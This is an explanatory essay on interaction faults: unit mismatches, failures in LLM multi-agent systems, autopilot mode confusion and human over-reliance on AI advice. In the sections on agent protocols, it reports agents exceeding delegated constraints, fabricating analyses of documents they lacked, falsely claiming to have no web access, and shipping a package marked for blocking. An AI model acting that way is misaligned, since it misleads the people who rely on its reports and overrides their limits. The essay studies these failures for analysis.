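An early public statement, NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, reported that one team had used English units and the other metric, without identifying either as wrong. The interface document had already settled which unit was right, so the accident was less like the one in the desert, where the rover and the operator each followed a defensible convention, than this wording suggests. SM_FORCES broke its specification and the navigation software met its own, so a tester who compared SM_FORCES with the document would have found the fault without involving the navigators.

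The loss is therefore a clear example of a semantic mismatch, because the message meant one thing to the sender's program and another to the receiver's. It is a poor example of a fault that lies in neither party. Whose fault it was is a separate question, which depends on what the two parties had agreed.

Engineers can sometimes turn a semantic mismatch into a syntactic one by making the meaning part of the form. If every number in the file had carried its unit, the navigation software could have rejected "pound-seconds" automatically. The label could still be wrong, for example if a programmer had SM_FORCES print "newton-seconds" beside a number in pound-seconds. Labels also work best for things like units, which are few and have definitions everyone accepts. Most words people use to describe work, such as "finished" or "approved", lack such definitions.

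### Language models writing to each other

LLM agents often exchange ordinary sentences full of such words. Syntactic mismatches are rare when only models read the messages, because a language model can reply to almost any sentence. They become more common when conventional code has to read a model's output.

*MASLab* (2025), which brings many systems of cooperating LLM agents into one codebase, gives an example from the AgentVerse framework. At one step, a model must list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, format errors accounted for 53 per cent of AgentVerse's failures on a set of exam questions and 57 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers examined this case because its results were an outlier, so these shares are not typical. Such failures are easier to notice than an agent misunderstanding a sentence, because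 they leave the system without a final answer, while a misunderstanding usually does not.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) to classify what goes wrong in systems of this kind. They derived its categories from traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did. They counted a run as a failure if it did not achieve the objectives of its task. To check that other people could apply the categories consistently, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That agreement is high, but 15 traces is a small sample for 14 failure modes.

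According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection later grew to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model. MAST groups its 14 modes into system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares in an earlier version, with a little over 200 traces, as 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 per cent respectively. The figures have since changed, and *Maat* (2026), which presents a tool for checking the work that agents pass to one another, omits the frequencies of individual modes because those in the latest revision differ from the ones in its own earlier drafts. The older shares are therefore less precise than their two decimal places suggest.

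The Berkeley group also tried some obvious repairs to ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company. They rewrote the role descriptions and changed how the agents passed work to one another. Together these changes raised the success rate on a set of programming tasks by roughly 15 percentage points, though most tasks still failed. Poorly written roles were thus part of the problem, but the experiment does not show whether the remaining failures came from the individual agents or from their interactions.

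The 37 per cent for misalignment between agents is not necessarily the share of interaction faults, because MAST classifies what a reader can see in a log, and the same log entry can have different causes. One of its modes is ignoring another agent's input. Suppose one agent writes that a customer logs in with her phone number, and a second agent tries her email address anyway. If the second agent received the message and ignored it, the fault is internal to that agent, although two agents were involved.

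Withholding information is another mode in the same category. Suppose the first agent's instructions are to report only errors, and the second agent's are to use the email address unless it hears otherwise. The first agent never mentions the phone number, and the login fails. Because both agents followed their instructions, this is an interaction fault in the full sense, like the one in the desert. An investigator needs to know each agent's instructions as well as what it wrote to tell the two cases apart.

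The other two categories are also mixed. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies MAST to groups of agents that adapt how they work together, describes system design issues as violations of task or role specifications and missing stopping conditions. A missing stopping condition is an internal fault in the surrounding program. An agent that violates its task specification may also have an internal fault, or the specification may have been ambiguous and the agent followed a reading that its author did not intend. Verification failures are mostly vulnerabilities, as Avižienis and colleagues define the term, because the agent that checks the work did not produce the error but let it through.

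*The Ineliminable Anchor* treats the three categories as places where a check could go: the specifications agents receive, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for completing the task. This is probably the safest way to use them, since an investigator can choose which part of the system to examine without assuming in advance what is wrong there.

Later researchers have found cases that fit MAST only loosely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one team, criticism from the other agents eliminated a correct minority view, which MAST classifies as a communication breakdown. In another, the later agents in a sequence did not check whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence, and the team reported a confident figure. A third team drifted to a midpoint between its members'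 views, which matched no single MAST failure mode. The agents in the first team may have understood one another, in which case their failure was not a mismatch.

### What agent protocols settle

Two open standards are meant to make LLM agents easier to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, links a model to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which the Linux Foundation has hosted since 2025, lets agents find one another and exchange messages even when different organisations run them. Both define the form of messages in detail. For instance, an MCP tool has a name, a schema for its inputs and a plain-language description. The schema can require a distance to be a number, but a model normally has to learn from the description whether that number is in metres or feet.

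In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, mostly from the software company Salesforce, tested how much the choice of protocol matters. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, such as preparing a legal document, resolving a customer's complaint or negotiating a contract. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files, credentials and instructions. Messages were the only connection between agents. Results varied with the number of agents and the length of the messages, but did not change systematically when the researchers replaced A2A with a direct relay.

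The researchers conclude that nothing in the protocol reconciles what two agents believe. A fact could appear in the conversation but never reach the right field of either agent's records. In one scenario about a security incident, an agent named the true host computer in its prose but entered a decoy in the field that counted. Although the protocol did not require it, some agents avoided such conflicts by reading the terms back in ordinary language before filing them, "so our two copies reconcile line by line", as one wrote.

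Several of the 20 failure modes that Shekkizhar and colleagues identified closely resemble faults in older systems. When one agent delegated part of its task to another, it often dropped or altered a constraint, such as a price ceiling, much as the rover's planner passed on a start time without the reason for it. When the constraint came from a user, an agent can then exceed what its user meant to delegate. Agents also asked others to analyse documents, such as a contract, that only the sender had. Some receivers replied that they did not have the document, while others produced an analysis from assumptions without mentioning that it was missing.

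Lead agents, which submitted the final work, often did so before the other agents had replied, and this happened more in larger teams. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, current A2A systems cannot distinguish a request that is still in progress from one that will never be answered. A lead agent that stops waiting may therefore not be defective itself. By contrast, when a lead agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided" without contacting the agent that held it, the fault was largely internal to the lead agent, because it had not used the available directory of agents.

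A false message could then spread through the team. One agent reported that it had no web access because its usual browser tool was switched off, although it could still fetch web pages with typed commands. In cases like this, the other agents accepted the claim and stopped trying. Across all the runs, the researchers found no agent that refetched a document or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim, whereas the navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter did notice that their data conflicted.

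These results show that such failures occur with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how common they are in ordinary use. The researchers built the scenarios to expose failures and relied heavily on other AI agents to label the logs, with people checking the most important labels. They also ran each model in software suited to it, so they could not fully separate the model's effects from the software's. The comparison between protocols suggests that a better connection will not repair a misunderstanding. However, the agents wrote in natural language whichever connection they used, so a protocol that specifies more of the meaning might still help.

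Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend message fields that state what an agent can do, where a claim came from and what the receiver may disclose. This is the same idea as printing a unit beside a number. *Maat* checks, each time one agent hands work to another, that all required fields are present and that names match from one message to the next. This check would catch an agent that left out the customer's login, if someone had listed the login as required. It would not catch the agent that wrongly reported having no web access, because that agent would have filled in the web access field with "no".

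A field also has little effect if the sender and receiver disagree about what it requires. In one of the software scenarios, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", and the release agent shipped it anyway. The release agent had received the marking correctly, but the protocol didn't require it to comply.

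## Mode confusion between operator and machine

The meaning of a message can also depend on the state of the machine that receives it. Pressing the accelerator moves a car forwards in drive and backwards in reverse. Engineers call such states modes. Mode confusion occurs when an operator is mistaken about which mode a machine is in, and so expects the wrong behaviour.

Suppose a Mars rover has three modes. In Parked, it stays where it is until the operator sends "go". In Driving, it follows its route. If the battery runs low on the way, the rover switches to Resting, stops to recharge, and then sets off again by itself. The operator's training covered only Parked and Driving, so when she sees the wheels have stopped, she believes the rover is parked. She extends its arm and starts drilling into a rock. An hour later the battery is full, and the rover drives off with the drill still in the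 rock.

A slip is different from mode confusion. The operator knows the rover is parked and means to extend the arm, but she clicks "go" by accident. A display fault is different too, because her screen wrongly shows "Parked" while the rover is driving. Better training about Resting would prevent neither. A slip can lead to mode confusion, for example if she tries to change the mode, misses the button and goes on as if she had pressed it.

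If the manual doesn't mention Resting, the drilling accident is an interaction fault like the one in the desert test, because the rover meets its specification and the operator follows the manual. If the manual explains Resting and she forgot, she is partly at fault, but it is still worth asking why two modes with such different consequences look the same on her screen.

### Comparing the machine with the mental model

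An operator's mental model is their internal picture of how a system works. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) proposes writing this model as a state machine, which is a list of states with rules for which state follows each event. He describes the real system in the same way, feeds the same events to both, and looks for a sequence after which the two no longer match.

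After "go", the rover and the operator's mental model are both in Driving. After "battery low", the rover is in Resting but the mental model is in Parked. The operator doesn't notice the difference, because the wheels stop in both modes. The rover doesn't do anything her model rules out until after "battery full". She is therefore surprised some time after the confusion began, which makes it harder for her to work out what went wrong.

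A model checker, the type of tool that found mistakes in Remote Agent, can automate this search. It starts with both descriptions in Parked, tries every possible event, records each new pair of states, and repeats this from each new pair until no more appear. If it reaches a pair that breaks a condition set by the engineer, it prints the sequence of events that led there. The rover has three modes and the mental model two, so it has at most six pairs to examine, but Rushby notes that such tools routinely handle tens of millions of states.

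The two descriptions don't have to match in every detail. The rover may have heater settings that the operator has never heard of, but her simpler model is good enough as long as they don't affect what she has to do. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2002) therefore reduce both descriptions to what matters for safety before comparing them. They knew of no earlier rigorous definition of mode confusion.

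Their definition describes behaviour by pairs (s, X), where s is a sequence of events that can happen and X is a set of events that the system may then refuse to perform. (The underlying theory calls these pairs "failures", which has nothing to do with failure in the sense used so far.) Let M be the machine's safety-relevant behaviour as the operator perceives it, and let U be her safety-relevant mental model. There is no mode confusion if both of these conditions hold:

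- every sequence of events possible in M is also possible in U
- every pair (s, X) of M is also a pair of U

The first condition requires that the machine never do anything the operator thinks impossible. The rover violates it because the sequence "go, battery low, battery full, wheels turn" is possible in M but not in U. The second requires that the machine never fail to do something the operator is counting on. A telephone that gave neither a ringing tone nor a busy tone after someone dialled a number would violate this condition.

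The conditions apply in one direction only, so U may allow more than M does. An operator who knows that a stopped rover may or may not move again will not be surprised either way and will keep the arm folded. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) observe in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* that other researchers who used model checkers required the two descriptions to be equivalent, and argue that this is stricter than necessary. They accept that uncertainty has a drawback, since a person who has to keep many possibilities in mind may lose track of them.

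### An autopilot that cancelled an instruction

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer's report on the study describes five cases in which an aircraft left its assigned altitude. These cases show that trained crews can lose track of an autopilot in realistic conditions, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

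In one case, air traffic control told a crew to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain set 5,000 on the autopilot's panel, which armed "altitude capture", an instruction to level off at that height. He also set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain raised the climb rate to about 4,000 feet a minute, which took the autopilot out of the levelling mode. With the capture disarmed, nothing limited the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft went through its assigned altitude. He stepped in, and it levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it.

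Rushby gave the imaginary pilot a simple mental model in which capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot cancels it. He then set a condition that the pilot's model must show capture as on exactly when the real autopilot has it armed or is levelling off. In 0.24 seconds, the checker found this sequence:

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture really armed? | Capture on in the pilot's model? |
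|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb at a set rate | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Climb at a set rate | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Level off | No | Yes |
| Pilot changes the climb rate | Climb at a set rate | No | Yes |

The third row meets the condition because the aircraft is still levelling off. The last row violates the condition and matches what happened in the simulator.

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining a formal description by hand, and had suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change and ran the checker again, it found that pressing the button to hold the current altitude now disarmed the capture, which the pilot's model did not predict. He fixed that and found another disagreement. If the capture button was pressed a second time while the aircraft was levelling off,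 the capture was cancelled in the pilot's model, but the aircraft continued to level off. After a further change, the checker found no disagreement in any of the seven states the system could reach.

Each of these runs took a fraction of a second, so a designer could try many repairs in an afternoon. However, Rushby writes that he had no idea whether his description matched the real autopilot. His results show that the method can find a known problem and expose side effects of a repair, but not that the repaired MD-88 would be safe.

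He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief about the capture at random, and the checker then found many errors. Next he added a light that is on whenever capture is armed, and had the modelled pilot look at it before every action. The pilot could then always predict the result of the next action. This result depends on the pilot looking at the light, but in the simulator the captain had a tenth of a second between the mode change and his own action, which is too short to read a display.

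Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots lose track of modes, recommended measures that depend less on pilots glancing at the right moment. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, these include fewer and simpler modes, showing pilots how future conditions may change the mode, and using sound or touch as well as sight. Sarter and Woods also recommended training pilots in how to direct their attention.

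### The accident near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew switched to a different type of approach when the controller warned that the one they had planned would mean a delay. The captain told his co-pilot that the final descent would be at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft instead descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and struck a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

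The rate that an angle produces depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground:

descent rate = ground speed × tan(angle)

At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 820 feet a minute, since the aircraft covers about 14,180 feet a minute and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives 800 feet a minute at normal approach speed. Bredereke and Lankenau give about 1,000, which would be right at about 170 knots. By either figure, the aircraft was descending more than three times as fast as the captain had announced.

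RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* reports that the aircraft began its descent at 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from a radio beacon, and hit the ground about two miles further on, at 2,620 feet. It should have been at 4,300 feet at that point.

The A320's autopilot could descend at a chosen angle or at a chosen vertical speed. A button in the middle of the control panel switched between the two modes. Further to the right, a single knob set the value for both, and a single window displayed it. One click of the knob changed the angle by 0.1 degrees or the vertical speed by 100 feet a minute. Starting from zero, 33 clicks therefore gave either 3.3 degrees, displayed as "-3.3", or 3,300 feet a minute, displayed as "-33". A label showed which mode was active, but the digits were three times as large as the label.

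To start the descent, a pilot was supposed to press the button, turn the knob and pull it out. A pilot who forgot the button could still make the aircraft descend by turning and pulling the knob, and so would seem to have succeeded. The commission of investigation noted that pilots under pressure tend to drop the steps that seem least necessary, and that the layout made pressing the button easy to drop.

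The recordings and later tests indicated that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode and that nobody had changed the mode as the descent began. They could not show what the crew believed. The commission kept three explanations:

- The crew thought they had selected the angle mode, because they had forgotten to change modes or had not done it properly. This would be mode confusion.
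- They set the wrong value, dialling in the digits from the briefing mechanically. If they knew the mode was vertical speed, this would be a slip.
- The control unit failed, either because the button did not work or because the unit passed a corrupted value to the autopilot. This would be an internal fault in the machine.

According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary in *Airbus A320-111*, the commission judged a mode error or a wrong value "quite probable" and a failure of the control unit "very improbable", but did not establish any of them conclusively. Strasbourg has become a standard example of mode confusion, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence. That reading is more specific than the inquiry's conclusion, though, because the summary gives a single rating to the mode error and the wrong value together.

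The commission found no direct causal link between the layout of the controls and the accident, but it concluded that the design of the vertical mode controls "could have contributed", according to an extract from Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*. Pilots often made errors of this type during A320 training, and a few cases in service had led to dangerous situations, which is one reason to suspect the design. Inexperience may also have contributed. The captain had flown 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61, and no earlier aircraft had offered an automatic angle mode.

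None of the three explanations accounts for why neither pilot noticed the steep descent. They were discussing the aircraft's lateral position and configuration, and had almost stopped checking the vertical path. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain extended the airbrakes. He had apparently seen that the speed was too high and corrected it without asking why it was rising. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted the crew whatever the cause of the descent.

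Airbus aircraft later showed the vertical speed with two more digits, so "-33" became "-3300". Like a unit printed beside a number, the extra digits make a difference in meaning visible. They would help a pilot who had chosen the wrong mode or dialled in the wrong value, so the change was worth making even though nobody knew which mistake the pilot had made.

### Whose mental model?

The formal method needs a written mental model, which researchers have to infer by interviewing people, watching them work or studying their training material. Bredereke and Lankenau call extracting an individual's model "notoriously difficult and expensive". People's models change as they learn and forget, and during a task they use only the knowledge that seems relevant. Pilots with the same training may therefore have different models, and the model a pilot uses may vary from day to day.

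Rushby replies that a plausible mental model is enough to find designs likely to cause mistakes, so a designer doesn't need any particular pilot's model. If an autopilot surprises an imaginary pilot who believes what the training manual teaches, it will probably surprise some real ones too. This argument is convincing when the checker finds a problem, but less so when it finds none, since real pilots may hold a different model that nobody has tested.

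Rushby has also argued that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. If so, differences between pilots matter little. The claim fits the MD-88 case better than the Strasbourg crash, because a pilot who understood both of the A320's descent modes perfectly could still have forgotten to press the button.

Designers can also decide what the operator's model should be. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, propose a formal procedure that generates the interface and the user manual, so operators learn the same model that the designers checked. Operators will still simplify this model with use, but perhaps in predictable ways. Denis Javaux and Peter Polson suggest that people unconsciously drop the parts they rarely need, and Rushby proposes applying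 the same simplifications to the manual's model and checking the result. For the rover, this would mean checking a model without Resting, because an operator who sees that mode twice a year is likely to forget it.

A more basic criticism is that many accidents blamed on mode confusion are failures of perception. Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson argue that people tend to look for evidence that the machine is in the mode they expect and overlook evidence that it is not. The captain's use of the airbrakes at Strasbourg could be an example. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition includes such cases, since M is the machine as the operator perceives it, but researchers still have to find out what a tired pilot will notice. Rushby accepts that his method does not cover excessive demands on attention. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby later combined the method with simulations of pilots and automation in *Example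 of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013).

### Machines without listed modes

An autopilot's designers can list its modes because they wrote them. A neural network that drives a car or writes software has no such list, and nobody can read one off its weights. The definition of mode confusion can still apply to it because Bredereke and Lankenau define a mode entirely by the machine's external behaviour, as a "potential future behaviour", meaning everything the machine might do or refuse to do from now on. A parked rover and a resting rover look the same, but Parked and Resting are different modes because a resting rover can set off by itself.

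In this sense, the Waymo cars of autumn 2025 had at least two modes when they stopped for a school bus. Some were going to wait until the bus had finished, and others were about to move out of its way. A student at the kerb could not tell which kind of car was in front of her. LLM agents can have the same problem with each other. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that current A2A systems cannot distinguish a request in progress from one that will never be answered. These are two modes that look identical to the waiting agent.

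With a learned system, engineers lose the ability to search completely for mode confusions. A model checker needs a description of the machine with a manageable number of states, and a network that takes in video or ordinary sentences doesn't have one. Engineers can still run the system many times and compare its behaviour with what users expected. This may reveal mode confusions, but Rushby wanted to supplement this kind of test because it covers only a small fraction of what the machine and the person might do together.

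The conventional software around a learned model often has listed modes, which engineers can still check. For example, a programming agent might have a Propose mode, in which it only suggests changes, and an Apply mode, in which it makes them. If a user asks the agent to clear out old files, believing it is in Propose when it is in Apply, the user expects a list but loses the files. An engineer can describe the two modes and the switch between them as a state machine, and treat the language model as a component that may issue any command at any time. If a model checker finds no sequence in which a command changes a file while the screen shows "Propose", that result holds whatever the language model does, provided the description of the surrounding software is right. Rushby reasons the same way when he lets events in his autopilot model occur in impossible orders, since a system that is safe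 under all of those orders is also safe under the ones that can occur.

This approach works for a firm limit, such as never changing files in Propose. It does little to predict what the agent will do in Apply, where almost any action is possible. A user who expected anything would never be surprised, so her mental model would meet the formal definition, but it would not help her decide what to ask the agent to do.

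An update can also make a user's accurate model of a machine wrong. Rushby suggested checking a pilot's model of the A320 against the larger A340 to find out what pilots would need to relearn when they changed aircraft. People who deal with a driverless car may get no retraining when it is updated. After Waymo's August 2025 release, its cars behaved differently beside a stopped school bus but looked the same from the outside.

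## Over-reliance and under-reliance

An operator who knows which mode a machine is in still has to decide whether to accept what it proposes. *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* names two faults she can commit. "Misguided optimism" means accepting a wrong decision, and "incredulity" means refusing a right one. She commits the first if she approves the hypothetical Mars rover's planned route across soft sand, and the second if the ground is firm but she sends the rover the long way round.

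In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on a machine "misuse" and the neglect of a useful one "disuse". John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), linked both to trust, since too much trust tends to produce over-reliance and too little tends to produce under-reliance. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and called trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

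An operator can trust a machine the right amount on average and still not know when it is wrong. If she knows that nine in ten of the rover's routes are good, her trust is calibrated, but she can't tell which route is the bad one. To judge individual routes, she has to trust the rover more on gravel, where it performs better, than on sand.

People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained this by how people divide their attention. Someone with other work to do gives little attention to a machine that is usually right. A machine can also over-rely on a person, as the Waymo car did when it accepted a remote agent's wrong answer about a school bus.

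### When checking makes things worse

Suppose the machine's advice is right with probability *a*. The person accepts right advice with probability *r*. When the advice is wrong, she replaces it with the right answer with probability *s*. If rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong answer, then

team accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*

If *a* = 0.90, *r* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.30, then out of 1,000 routes the rover proposes 900 good ones and 100 bad ones. The operator approves 855 of the good routes and spoils the other 45, and she corrects 30 of the bad ones. The team gets 885 right, an accuracy of 0.885. If she had approved everything without looking, the team would have got 900 right.

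The team beats the machine when *ar* + (1 − *a*)*s* > *a*. Subtracting *ar* from both sides gives (1 − *a*)*s* > *a*(1 − *r*), which means that she must correct more bad advice than she spoils good advice. Rearranged, the condition is

*s* / (1 − *r*) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.90, the right-hand side is 9, so she must reject and correct wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects right advice. If she still rejects 5 per cent of the good routes, *s* has to exceed 0.45. The condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves. At *a* = 0.99 the ratio is 99, and an operator who rejects 5 per cent of good routes cannot meet it, because *s* would have to exceed 4.95 and a rate cannot be greater than 1.

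Telling the operator to be more suspicious may therefore backfire, because suspicion usually affects good and bad advice alike:

| Operator | *r* | *s* | Team accuracy when *a* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.900 |
| Checks as in the example | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.885 |
| Is more suspicious of every route | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.860 |
| Is better at telling bad routes from good | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.923 |

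However, the formula counts every mistake equally, which is wrong for many jobs. If spoiling a good route delays the mission by one day and driving a bad one delays it by 100, the operator in the example wastes 45 days and saves 3,000. She should keep checking, even though doing so lowers the team's accuracy.

### Ignoring an alarm

Similar arithmetic can justify an operator who ignores a machine. Suppose one drive in 1,000 is dangerous, and the rover's alarm sounds on 99 per cent of dangerous drives and 5 per cent of safe ones. Over 100,000 drives, the alarm sounds on 99 of the 100 dangerous drives and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are genuine, or about one in 51.

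An operator who dismisses an alarm will be right 98 times in 100, but whether she should dismiss it depends on how much time she would lose by investigating and by ignoring a real danger. If stopping to investigate takes a day, ignoring the alarm makes sense as long as a real danger would set the mission back less than about 51 days. She can reasonably ignore it if the worst outcome is a stuck wheel that takes ten days to free, but she should stop every time if a fall could end the mission.

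Someone investigating an accident sees a genuine alarm that the operator ignored. To judge her fairly, he also needs to know about the false alarms. Fixing the alarm may be better than trying to change her behaviour. If it sounded on 0.5 per cent of safe drives instead of 5 per cent, about one alarm in six would be genuine, and she would have much more reason to stop.

### Experiments on people working with AI

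*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). They did worse than the better of the two alone, person or AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The rover's operator would fit this pattern if she got 80 per cent of routes right by herself, since their joint score of 88.5 per cent is higher than hers and lower than the rover's.

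The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments tested different tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the team 69. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 and the team 90. By the formula, the team classifying birds must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes, because it would have needed to correct that many to reach 90 even if it had accepted all the right advice.

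This comparison suggests that *r* and *s* describe a person paired with a machine on a particular task, rather than a trait of the person, such as gullibility. One explanation, which Vaccaro and colleagues propose but did not test, is that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

Most of these experiments used older AI than the language models people now consult. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The pattern is similar, with people and AI together doing better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes allow the second comparison, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction,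 and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

Neither analysis proves that organisations should remove people. Both use the better performer in each experiment as the baseline, and an organisation may not know in advance which one that will be. The results also vary widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

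### Professionals given wrong advice

Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by putting mistakes into the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each of 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since the other three cases were the same for both groups, the effect on the cases with errors was probably larger than this average.

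The physicians did not have to look at the advice, but about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped, only that it did not fully prevent over-reliance.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered multiple-choice dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

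The counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (*a* = 0.875). The physicians finished with the right answer in 577 of those (*r* = 0.90) and in 31 of the 92 where the AI was wrong (*s* = 0.34). The AI alone would have scored 87.5 per cent, about five points more than the physicians who used it. To match its score at that *r*, they would have had to correct about 73 per cent of its mistakes. The physicians relied too little on the AI when it was right and too much when it was wrong, so raising or lowering their overall trust in it would not have solved both problems. These decisions were answers to exam questions, which did not require the AI to examine a patient.

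In other studies the harm was smaller. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments in which pathologists first judged whether more than 25 per cent of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, and then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times (about 7 per cent of assessments) and corrected a mistake 29 times. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologists' diagnoses were less accurate with the AI than without it in 32 observations, and only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of adopting an AI error.

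An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is at the other extreme. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

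These percentages are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. The mammogram figures cover only cases with wrong advice. The comparison also depends on how easy the mistakes were to recognise, which few of the studies measured.

Under-reliance gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like caution. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. Having the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good advice, and others may never have received it, since the quality of a model's answer depends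 on the question.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Programmers who use an LLM agent can face such decisions hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had earlier quoted the company's figure as 93 per cent.

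A high approval rate is weak evidence of over-reliance. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent. How often people stop the dangerous command matters more, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which fits the explanation based on attention.

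The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Users may be more careful with their own files. Users do take some questions seriously, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A rejected plan need not contain an error, though, because the user may want something else.

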